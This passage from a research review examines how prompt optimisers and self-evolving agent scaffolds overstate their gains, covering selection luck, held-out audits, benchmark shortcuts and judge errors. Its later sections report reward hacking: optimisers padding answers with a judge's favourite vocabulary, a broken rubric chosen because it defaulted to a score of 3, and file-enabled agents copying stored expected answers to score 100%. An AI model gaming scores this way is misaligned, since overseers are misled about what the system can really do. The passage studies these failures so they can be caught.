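Hu and Tang also ran two published optimisers, with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and Qwen3.8-27B as the optimiser model. The table compares the gain on the validation items, which the optimisers use to choose the prompt they return, with the gain on the 600 held-out items. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 scored answers, or at least 2,000 in the rows that start from a strong prompt.

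| Optimiser and task | Measured gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
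| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The test scores that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA are free of this inflation, because they come from separate questions that GEPA did not use to choose its prompts, so luck on the validation questions does not carry over. The inflated number is the validation score that an engineer sees in the optimiser's log. GEPA's real gain of 19 points on TREC is also large, although the validation score showed a gain twice that size.

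Validating on more items did not give GEPA a better prompt. With a budget of 1,000 scored answers, it could make about 40 revisions using 16 validation items but only three to five using 256, so the smaller number of revisions offset the gain in precision. MIPROv2 ran the same number of trials with either set, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain but took 16 times as much evaluation. The formula correctly predicts the direction of these effects but not always their size. When GEPA's winning score greatly overstated the improvement, the overstatement was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount, perhaps because GEPA had already used the validation items to choose which prompts to revise.

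### What changes when a search reuses its items

The formula assumes fresh items in every round, but most searches score every candidate on the same items. If the current prompt won partly by luck, it keeps its lucky score in later comparisons, and a new candidate has to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. With 16 items, the measured gain of rewrites accepted in the first round was too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the predicted 9.0. For rewrites that replaced an earlier winner, it was too high by 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7 for fresh items. This fits lock-in but doesn't prove it, because the candidates may also share some of the current prompt's luck.

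The obvious remedy, drawing new items in every round, lowered the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points in the one setting where the researchers tried it. The loop accepted twice as many rewrites, and more of them were harmful. With only three seeds, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that lock-in also keeps a good prompt from being replaced by a rewrite that scored well by luck.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of stricter acceptance rules. Its method treats each decision as a series of bets on the items that only one of the two prompts answers correctly. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when the new prompt is right and shrinks by half when the old one is right. The loop accepts the new prompt only if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run with some losses. If the new prompt is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so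 the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the program checks.

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection items. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was one large, known improvement. The simple rule of keeping every change that scored higher accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no real gain. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The simple rule then accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost no changes, and accuracy barely fell.

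These results are compatible with the pre-registered study because the tasks differ. A strict rule does well when there is one big improvement to find, or none. On TREC, several moderate improvements were available, and strict rules rejected many of them. ZayxShawn also found that PACE captured only 14 points of a milder 18-point improvement. With 16 items, a candidate would need wins on half of them to pass.

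PACE's guarantee covers only one decision, so a run that tests 20 useless candidates can still accept up to one on average. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee fails if the search first picks the best of several candidates or has already used the items to choose earlier prompts. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) derives a bound that allows for reusing items. It counts the histories that could have led to a given acceptance, using the fact that only accepted changes alter the agent. Over 20 decisions, the first acceptance has 20 possible histories and the third has 1,140. The bound also indicates how many validation tasks an agent needs to keep the possible loss below a chosen limit.

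### Scores that move when nothing has changed

A score can also change when the same prompt answers the same items again. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) includes a control in which the agent never changes. Its success rate on 20 office tasks fell from 45% to 40% between two passes, from 60% to 45% in another pair, and from 55% to 30% in a third. If the passes in each pair had come from an old and a new version, the acceptance rule would have rejected the new one each time. A rise of the same size would have counted as a large improvement.

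In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of control into an audit. They studied models that retrain their own weights, but the method applies equally to prompts. They ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained versions. On 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem, the untrained model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Most of these changes arose because the server processes requests in batches, which slightly alters the calculations. When the researchers sent the requests one at a time, changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4.

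Running the control once is not enough either. A common measure of new ability counts problems that a model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. Between two evaluations of 128 attempts each, the untrained model seemed to gain 7 of 25 previously unsolved problems. All seven were single lucky answers, so requiring two correct answers eliminated the false gains. But over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of problems. Xu and colleagues found that the estimate stabilised only after about nine separate evaluations of the untrained model.

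For a prompt search, the equivalent is to score the starting prompt several times and see how much the score varies. This measures the noise from rerunning but not the effect of which items happened to be selected, because every rerun uses the same items.

### Auditing the gain on unused items

The simplest remedy is to set some items aside and score only the starting and final prompts on them. Hu and Tang did this with 64 items, which takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. Across 151 runs of such loops, the selection items overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and scoring the two prompts on the held-out items removed this bias completely.

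A single audit can still substantially overstate or understate the gain. Its typical error was 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the selection-set gain, but the average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points. Doubling the audit to 128 items reduced the error to 4.4 points, and confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred items. With a selection set of 256 items, the 64-item audit was less accurate than the selection-set gain, with a typical error of 6.7 points instead of 4.7, because the audit's noise added more error than the selection set's small bias. The audit items also have to stay out of the selection process. If an engineer reruns the search because the audit result was disappointing, those items become part of that process.

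*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a more elaborate procedure for reporting the result of a finished search. SIREN freezes a shortlist of the best candidates, then splits a separate pool of questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set each candidate's weight and the other half to score the weighted mix. It then uses the results to compute a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the choice among candidates as well as in the scores.

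In 44 tests with a random prompt search on mathematics questions, the best candidate's score gave the right verdict on whether tuning had helped in only 21 cases, while SIREN was right in 42. The comparison favours SIREN, though, because its own weighting rule defines the right verdict. In these experiments, the rule gave a candidate with 40% accuracy a weight of 52.5% and one with 30% accuracy 47.5%. The reference value it produces is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a good candidate can beat it without luck. The best candidate scored 3.1 points above the reference. Picking the best candidate on one half of the question pool and scoring it on the other half lowered that score by only 0.8 points, so luck probably contributed less than a point with pools of over 1,000 questions.

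SIREN's guarantees also apply only once the shortlist is frozen, so they do not cover searches that keep generating new candidates in response to the results.

### The best prompt and the worst group

Researchers can still get an inflated score from a test set that played no part in the search if they try many prompts on it and report the best. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) examines prompts meant to help the group for which a model does worst. It compares 36 prompts on CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or harmless, across eight groups of people mentioned in the comments. The best prompt raised accuracy on the worst group by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 had been better than the starting prompt, the best would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average.

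They obtained this baseline by resampling the test comments thousands of times. In each resample, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain to leave only noise, then recorded the largest remaining value. The method needs no new model calls. Some gains still exceed the baseline. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance.

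Taking the lowest score across groups is a second selection, and it can hide real progress. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, the starting prompt scored lowest on Amharic. One of GEPA's prompts raised accuracy on Amharic by 6.1 points, but German then scored lowest, so the lowest score rose by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

With Gemma 3 12B as the task model, four prompts produced statistically significant gains on the group that had started out worst. Marchenko and Somov ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and none of the gains carried over to either model. Two of the prompts made at least one of these models significantly worse. Luck in the selection would explain a gain shrinking towards zero, but not a clear loss. The prompts had apparently adapted to Gemma's particular mistakes, which an audit on new items with Gemma would not reveal.

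### Choosing by Brier score on 100 questions

The same reasoning applies to prompts that an optimiser selects for calibration or forecasting. If two prompts give probabilities *p* and *p*′ for an event with outcome *y*, their Brier scores on that question differ by

$$(p'-y)^2-(p-y)^2 = p'^2-p^2-2y\,(p'-p)$$

Only the last term depends on the outcome, and its standard deviation is at most |*p*′ − *p*|. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) concludes that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by *δ*, chance moves the difference between their average scores over *N* questions by less than *δ*/√*N*. With 100 questions and forecasts that differ by about 0.1, this limit is 0.01, so a score gap must exceed about 0.02 to be convincing.

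That rule applies to two forecasters chosen in advance. For the best of four equally good prompts, the formula gives an apparent lead of up to about 0.007 over the average prompt. This is nearly as large as the real gains of about 0.01 that prompt optimisation might bring in forecasting. Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 prompts, with standard errors of about 0.005. If all of them had been equally good, the best would still have seemed to lead the average by roughly 0.007, half the improvement of 0.014 that the best one showed.

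*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) chose the prompt for an early forecasting system by comparing five simple prompts on 200 questions and keeping the one with the lowest Brier score, 0.246. The others scored 0.252, 0.261, 0.276 and 0.279. The winner's lead over the worst prompt is probably real, but its lead of 0.006 over the second-best could easily be chance.

Comparing prompts question by question helps, because hard questions then affect both sides equally. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, resamples the differences on individual questions and can detect a forecaster that is slightly but consistently better, which separate margins of error for the two scores would miss. Pairing does not correct for having picked the winner. To do that, the resampling has to include every prompt and record the largest lead each time, as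 Marchenko and Somov did. More questions also help, but slowly. Reducing the lead due to luck among four prompts from 0.007 to 0.002 would take about 1,300 questions instead of 100.

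## Whether evolved scaffolds help on new tasks and at equal cost

A search that tries five versions of a scaffold on the same tasks also attempts every task five times. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task, five attempts will include at least one success 83% of the time, even if the scaffold never changes. Some of the progress in a search log can therefore come from repeated attempts, in addition to the luck involved in picking the best-scoring version.

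Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that leading studies of scaffold evolution lacked two controls. The studies did not compare evolution with repeated attempts on the same budget, and they tested the final scaffold on the same tasks that had guided the search.

### Five attempts per task

Wang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the 89 command-line tasks from the Meta-Harness search. The task models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from the same scaffold, which gave the model one tool for running commands. Each method could attempt each task five times.

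- In parallel sampling, the agent makes five independent attempts and submits one.
- In sequential refinement, it reads a summary of its last attempt before trying again.
- In scaffold evolution, the model rewrites one shared scaffold after each round of attempts at all the tasks. The researchers used a published method called AHE, without the component that looks up ready-made scaffolds for the benchmark.
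- In per-task adaptation, the model rewrites the scaffold separately for each task.

The table shows the average success rate (%) across the three models. In the first column, the agents had no tests to check their work. In the other two, the benchmark's own tests were used to guide the search and select successful attempts.

| Method | Without tests | With tests | With tests, solved at least once in five attempts |
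|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task adaptation | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, parallel sampling gained 4 points by having the model choose among its own attempts, while evolution ended slightly below the unchanged scaffold. GPT-5.4's score fell the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%. Edits based only on the model's evaluation of its own work can evidently make a strong model perform worse.

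With tests, the gap between 69.7% for evolution and 82.0% for parallel sampling overstates evolution's disadvantage. Parallel sampling's figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passed, while evolution's is the success rate of a single attempt. With five attempts for every method, shown in the last column, evolution reached 79.0%. Better scaffolds should have solved more tasks in five attempts than the original did, but the rewritten ones scored 3 points lower. With ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was similar, at 86.5% for evolution and 88.7% for parallel sampling.

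A reusable scaffold could still be the better choice in the long run. Parallel sampling needs four extra attempts on every future task, and a user can reliably pick the right attempt only if a test exists. A search runs only once, and five rounds on 45 tasks take 225 attempts, about as many as parallel sampling adds over 56 new tasks. But the search is worthwhile only if the scaffold also helps on new tasks.

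### Thirty-four unseen tasks

To test whether evolved scaffolds help on new tasks, Wang and colleagues searched for better scaffolds on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The success rate rose from 63.3% to 64.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1% with GPT-5.4 and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% with GPT-5.4 mini, an average change of about zero. Doubling the budget with Claude Opus 4.6 did not help.

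With 34 tasks and two runs per model, a change of 1.2 points is less than one extra success, and the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. It does rule out a gain close to the increase from 67.6% to 82.0% that repeated attempts produced when tests were available.

Many of the edits were reasonable instructions to the agent to produce its output early, copy fragile files before changing them and check its work before finishing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a capable model can work out most of these steps within a single attempt, and that a command line is enough for most of the tasks it can solve. The hardest tasks stayed unsolved because they needed better reasoning. In per-task adaptation, many edits were notes for one task. One added the column names of a particular dataset to the prompt, which could not help with any other task.

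The result also depends on the method and the kind of task. In an appendix, *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) reports several searches, each run three times, on office tasks with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Meta-Harness raised success on the tasks used in the search from 51.1% to 57.8% but left it at 38.0% on held-out tasks. AHE, which gained nothing on Terminal-Bench, raised success on the held-out tasks to 47.3%.

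### Adapting the scaffold to a single game

Wang and colleagues found a large benefit when they changed both the tasks and the aim. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual games whose rules and goals the player must discover. For each level an agent completes, it earns credit in proportion to the square of the ratio of human actions to its own. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit.

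The researchers started with VISTA, a strong hand-built scaffold for these games, and switched off its written memory. In one condition, the agent could revise only its strategy, while in the others it could also rewrite parts of the scaffold as it played. The table shows the average score on the 25 public games, where 100 means completing every level about as efficiently as a person.

| What the agent could rewrite | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
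|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Written memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Full adaptation raised the score by about 80% with both models. It improved results on 19 of the 25 games with Claude Opus 4.8 and on 18 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The standard errors of the average gains are about 7 and 5 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

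Most of the benefit beyond memory seems to come from tools, small programs that the agents wrote for themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. With memory alone, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and completed all six levels in 256 actions.

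Each agent could take up to 2,000 game actions, but thinking and running its own tools did not count towards the limit. The comparison therefore holds the number of moves equal, but the adapting agents may have used much more computation. The scoring also favours the adapting agents, because it rewards working something out with a tool instead of testing it in the game.

A second experiment used five longer games from the EdgeBench benchmark and limited each agent to 12 hours, including the time spent rewriting the scaffold. This limit brought the comparison closer to equal resources, and the gains were smaller. The average best score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The starting scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex, which engineers had already tuned to these models. With only five games, either gain could be due to chance.

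The Terminal-Bench search was for one scaffold that would help with future jobs, while each scaffold in the games only had to help with the game in progress. A tool for comparing one game's symbols is useful on that game's later levels, but nobody expects it to work in another game. By Ren and colleagues' definition, such changes are adaptation within a task, and they become self-improvement only if they also help on later tasks.

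In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) used the same benchmark to test whether models can improve their own scaffolds. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each built three scaffolds from scratch. The model revised each scaffold twice after seeing detailed records from five games, and the researchers tested every version on 20 other games. Two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five games and by 2.8 points on the others (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), so the gain on the five games overstated the gain on the others by 5.6 points.

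Individual results rose and fell by large amounts, which the average does not show. One scaffold's score on unseen games rose from 29.2 to 53.6. Another's fell from 44.0 to 22.0 after revisions that also cut its cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18. Across all 27 scaffolds, performance improved on 13 of the unseen games and declined on seven. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) also reports both newly solved tasks and new failures for several scaffolds and kinds of task.

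The models could have kept an earlier version at any point, but all 54 revisions changed the code. Choosing the version with the best score on the five development games would have kept the original in nine cases and raised the average gain on unseen games to 4.5 points. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

### Studies that report transfer

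HarnessCompass produced larger gains on unseen tasks. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for a better scaffold using 50 of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, then tested it on the other 450, using GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off. The success rate on the unseen reports rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, or about 40 more bugs fixed. AHE reached 54.7% from the same starting point.

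HarnessCompass rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or file in the project under repair. The optimiser model's standing instruction includes the question "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?" With this restriction alone, success on unseen tasks reached 58.4%. Adding the agent's own complaints about the scaffold to the feedback then raised success on the search tasks from 62.0% to 66.0% but lowered it on unseen tasks to 55.8%. Editing code and written guidance separately, then merging the useful changes, raised success on unseen tasks to 60.4%.

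The difference from the Terminal-Bench result may be smaller than it looks. AHE's gain of 3 points on 450 bug reports would have been too small to detect on 34 command-line jobs. Switching off extended reasoning probably also left more room for the scaffold to help. The scaffold also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, though less, raising its success on the unseen reports from 70.2% to 73.6%.

A scaffold evolved by the Mendel Gödel Machine also improved results on other benchmarks. The method extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by showing the optimiser model two records at once, either from one agent on different tasks or from two agents on the same task. Comparing them should make it easier to tell a general weakness from a one-off failure. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved a scaffold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 60 programming exercises from Polyglot, then tested it unchanged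 on real bug reports. Success rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on a subset of SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Multilingual. HGM, an earlier method that uses one record at a time, scored 13.3% and 43.3% with the same budget of 200 task evaluations.

If both subsets had 60 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the gains are six and eight more bugs. The improvement is encouraging, but its exact size is uncertain, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent searches.

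They also gave a scaffold evolved on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks to two models not used in the search. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 50.0% to 66.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0%. These tests used the same 60 tasks as the search, so they show transfer to new models but not to new tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started well below the weaker Qwen model's 68.3%, which suggests that the original scaffold suited it badly.

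*OmniHarness-RSI* has the most complete test of reuse. In it, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds for answering questions about videos with sound. They used about 40% of each dataset for the search, 10% to choose a version and 50% for the final test. Accuracy on the three test sets rose by 8.9, 8.1 and 6.2 points. A scaffold evolved on one dataset also raised accuracy on the other two by 7.7 and 12.1 points.

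Ma and colleagues measured how much computation the scaffold used per question. The agent made 6% to 41% fewer calls to the planning model and looked at fewer video frames. It made slightly more tool calls on two datasets and fewer on the third. Extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

| Study | Unseen tasks from the same benchmark | Other benchmarks | Models not used in the search | Repeated attempts with the same budget |
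|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 34 tasks | No | No | Yes, on the search tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 450 tasks | No | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Full Polyglot set, including the search tasks | Yes | Yes, mostly on the search tasks | No |
| Ma and colleagues | About half of each dataset | Yes | No | No |

None of the three positive studies shows whether a few extra attempts with the original scaffold would have done as well. This matters less for a scaffold that people will reuse thousands of times than it does in a search log, because the evolved scaffold gets its score with one attempt per task. It still matters if that attempt uses more model calls than an attempt with the original scaffold, and only Ma and colleagues rule this out in any detail.

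### Shortcuts that work on the whole benchmark

Testing on unseen tasks reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on them. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut in LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option said that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was the right answer all 21 times. Three optimisation methods found this pattern and added it to the scaffold.

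The test questions contained the same pattern. With a Qwen model of 0.8 billion parameters, one evolved scaffold got all 53 test questions with this option right, but only 22 of the other 71. Most of the gain in the overall test score came from recognising one sentence, so the score overstates the improvement in mathematics.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, call this a benchmark-wide shortcut, meaning one that depends on how the benchmark presents all its tasks. A task-specific shortcut, such as recognising one question and opening the document that answers it, fails on new questions. In OfficeQA, agents answer questions from 697 US Treasury bulletins, and many questions depend on whether a table is in thousands or millions. The line after a statement of units begins a table 95.2% of the time, so an agent can learn to check the line above the table, and this rule works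 equally well on held-out questions.

To expose such a rule, Zhu and colleagues keep the questions, answers and documents the same but change how the benchmark presents them. Let *R* be the score on the original benchmark, *R_b* the score after the change, *H*₀ the starting scaffold and *H* the evolved one. The loss of gain is

$$\Delta_b = \big[R(H)-R(H_0)\big]-\big[R_b(H)-R_b(H_0)\big]$$

Changing how the tasks are presented may make them harder for every agent, and subtracting the starting scaffold's score accounts for this. If the evolved scaffold's lead disappears, the lead depended on the original presentation.

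The CHASE method builds this test into the search. After each edit, a second model looks for a change in how the tasks are presented that removes the gain. A program checks that the tasks themselves are still the same, and the method confirms the effect on new questions. From then on, a new scaffold has to keep most of its gain under that change.

The strongest evidence comes from 208 artificial bookkeeping tasks in which the researchers planted removable shortcuts. HarnessEvolve, a rival to CHASE that checks its edits on held-out tasks, gained 11.7 points with the shortcuts but only 3.0 without them. CHASE gained 5.3 points with them and 23.1 without. Removing the shortcuts cut the starting scaffold's score from 81.9% to 15.2%, so the task model must have relied on them before any optimisation.

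The results on real benchmarks are less clear. On 21 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, changing the layout of the bug reports and the order of fields in tool output reduced HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points. CHASE kept 10.5 of its 11.4 points, but it had selected its scaffold partly for robustness to this change. On OfficeQA, an early scaffold went from gaining 8.2 points to losing 5.1 when the search results were formatted differently, but this was on the 49 questions used to guide the search for scaffolds. On 76 sealed questions, HarnessEvolve gained only 1.3 points before the formatting change, and the change did not reduce that gain.

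Whether a rule is a shortcut also depends on the intended use. A company whose reports always state the units above the table would want its agent to look for them there, but the same rule is poor evidence of general skill in reading financial documents.

Ding and colleagues tried to estimate how much of a typical gain comes from shortcuts and how much from extra computation. They disabled any shortcuts they could find in an evolved scaffold and separately gave the starting scaffold as much computation as the evolved one used. In 21 combinations of method, model and benchmark that showed a clear gain on the search tasks, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%.

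The gain not attributed to shortcuts is only an upper limit on real improvement, since some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed. On SWE-bench, the method detected few shortcuts, so most of the gain was classed as possible improvement. Yet in two of those cases, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on unseen tasks. The estimate also depends on what counts as a shortcut. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, some evolved scaffolds stopped calling the language model and followed a fixed program that listed where objects such as tomatoes and soap are usually found. The program solved nearly every test task, but it would probably fail if the instructions were worded differently.

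### Where scaffold evolution has helped

Wang and colleagues suggest that scaffold evolution is most useful when the tasks leave room for improvement, give detailed feedback and are unfamiliar to the model. Their successful experiments used tasks with all three properties and had a different aim from the Terminal-Bench search, so they cannot show how much each property matters. Other studies provide some evidence on each.

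The evidence is clearest that detailed feedback helps. Ma and colleagues compared two ways of diagnosing failures, both starting from the same scaffold and limited to ten rounds. With a general diagnosis, scores on the test sets rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points. When the optimiser model had to identify whether the fault lay in finding evidence, interpreting it or combining sound and vision, they rose by 6.2 to 8.9 points. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, evolving scaffolds without tests lowered the average score.

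Unfamiliar tasks favour adapting during the task more than reusing the results later. An agent in a new game has a lot to learn, and its tools help on the next level. But Lehmann and Vahdati found little transfer between such games, whereas HarnessCompass improved performance on repairing Python projects, a familiar kind of task where the same working habits help repeatedly.

Even under good conditions, the result of one search may not be typical. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compared agents that store lessons in memory with the same agents without memory, running each three times. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, and in 11 of these by more than half. A lesson from an early task affects how the agent handles later ones, so small differences can grow. Even without memory, the best and worst runs on one group of web tasks differed by 4.4 points,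 a gap as large as many published improvements.

Some search methods give more stable results. *RRSI* (2026) limits the size of edits and allows for noise when deciding which to keep. It reports gains on every test set, including unfamiliar kinds of task. Repeating each search in full changed the results by at most 1.8 points. In *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026), the final scores of three independent searches had standard deviations of about half a point or less, and the method beat the best competing method by 1.3 to 3.0 points.

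Evolution needs room for improvement to help, but that room does not guarantee a gain. It did not help on the unseen Terminal-Bench tasks, even though more than a third of them were unsolved. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that the weakest of its task models usually gained most. That model gained 18 points on SWE-bench Verified, where it started at 23.6%, but only 1.1 points on a benchmark where it already scored 93.5%.

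Scaffolds also have less room to raise scores as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with a simple scaffold, while the best hand-built scaffolds raised its score to 100. GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 with a simple scaffold that preserves its reasoning between moves. It scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with the more elaborate scaffolds it built for itself in Lehmann and Vahdati's study.

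## What happens when optimisation exploits errors in the score

Testing on new tasks exposes gains that came from luck or memorised answers, but not an error that the scoring program repeats on every task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such an error in a loop for improving a judge model. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings.

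One rewrite replaced the whole grading rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge returned loose prose without the expected ratings, and the program that read its replies silently filled in a 3 every time. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the broken prompt. A person discovered the fault later.

A judge that always answers 3 can score well because 3 is near the middle of the ratings. Suppose people rate three projects 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.3. Answering 3 every time cuts the error to 0.7 but removes all information about which project is better. Selecting prompts by expected calibration error (ECE) can fail in the same way, because it can favour a prompt that always reports the same confidence.

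### Why more data does not help

The measured score of a candidate *c* on *n* tasks has three parts:

$$\hat S_n(c) = Q(c) + g(c) + \varepsilon_n(c)$$

*Q* is the candidate's true quality. The term *ε* is the random error from the particular tasks used, and it shrinks as the number of tasks, *n*, grows. The term *g* is the amount by which the score systematically overrates the candidate, and it does not depend on *n*. With unlimited data, the search picks the candidate with the highest *Q* + *g*, which may not have the highest *Q*.

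Suppose the help desk uses a judge model that gives higher scores to replies that sound confident. One prompt handles 76% of tickets well and scores 76%. Another handles only 70% well but sounds more confident and scores 85%. If the judge's verdicts on the two prompts differ for a quarter of the tickets, a search that tests both on 16 tickets picks the worse prompt about three times in four. With 256 tickets, it picks the worse prompt more than 99% of the time.

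*Goodhart's law* is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the formula, *g* may vary little among the prompts people ordinarily write, so the score ranks those prompts well. An optimiser also tries unusual prompts and keeps the ones with the highest scores, which favours prompts with a large *g*. An error that is the same for all candidates does no harm, because it doesn't change their order.

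An unequal error does more harm when the search can find it easily. Wahi argues that optimisation tends to satisfy the score instead of the goal when the score is learnable and easier to satisfy than the goal. For example, matching a judge's favourite vocabulary takes one line in a prompt, while finding more defects in contracts may take many. Some errors appear only once a system gets good. The crowd-based forecasting score, for instance, gives a bot a lower score when it forecasts better than the crowd.

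### Four classes of failure in one set of systems

Wahi ran prompt-optimisation loops for several months on ten sets of test cases, nine from contract and compliance review and one from code assessment. Wahi's field report sorts the failures by where the score went wrong.

| Class | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge rated the robustness of a program that steadily used up memory 4 out of 5; an expert gave it 1 | The error favours code that looks tidy |
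| Faults in the metric or the software around it | A new prompt returned correct answers as a list, which crashed the scoring program | A good prompt could score zero |
| Wrong reference answers | An import program recorded forbidden contract clauses as acceptable | The optimiser deleted correct rules |
| Reward hacking | The optimiser added the judge's preferred vocabulary to every explanation | The score rose and the work stayed the same |

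The wrong reference answers caused lasting damage. In one case, the agent correctly flagged an agreement that lacked required tax clauses, but the reference answer listed the agreement as fine, so the judge counted a false alarm. The optimiser treated this as a failure and removed the tax rules from the prompt, which made the agent worse at its job. In a one-off evaluation, the same error would have produced only one wrong mark.

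The vocabulary case did not depend on a faulty label. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The size of the rise is less certain. If this result came from one of the compliance sets, which have at most 19 cases each, the two percentages must cover different numbers of cases, since 23.1% is 3 out of 13 and 80.0% could be 12 out of 15.

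Some agents with access to files found stored results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected text. On 47 contract cases, they scored 100%. After Wahi removed the file tools and the stored results, the same prompt scored 68.1%. On five other sets, the score was also 100% with access and between 35.3% and 88.9% without. Held-out cases would not have revealed the copying if their answers had been in the same folder. These agents also passed a faulty case that required them to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. This was a clue that they were copying, because no honest analysis would give that answer.

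Improving the judge's instructions was difficult. Four revisions of the code-rating rubric lowered the judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings from 25 of 54 projects (46.3%) to 23 (42.6%). Having the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, raised agreement to 28 projects (51.9%). Chance could explain much of the difference between these results. People had rated only 15 of the projects, and a model tuned to their ratings rated the rest.

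The report is good evidence that such failures occur, because most of them have a traceable cause, but it provides little evidence of how common they are. A single author collected them while working on other goals, using one family of models and internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The test sets have 9 to 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from one run. On the smallest set, one more passing case accounts for the rise from 88.9% to 100%.

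### Retraining, selecting answers and rewriting prompts

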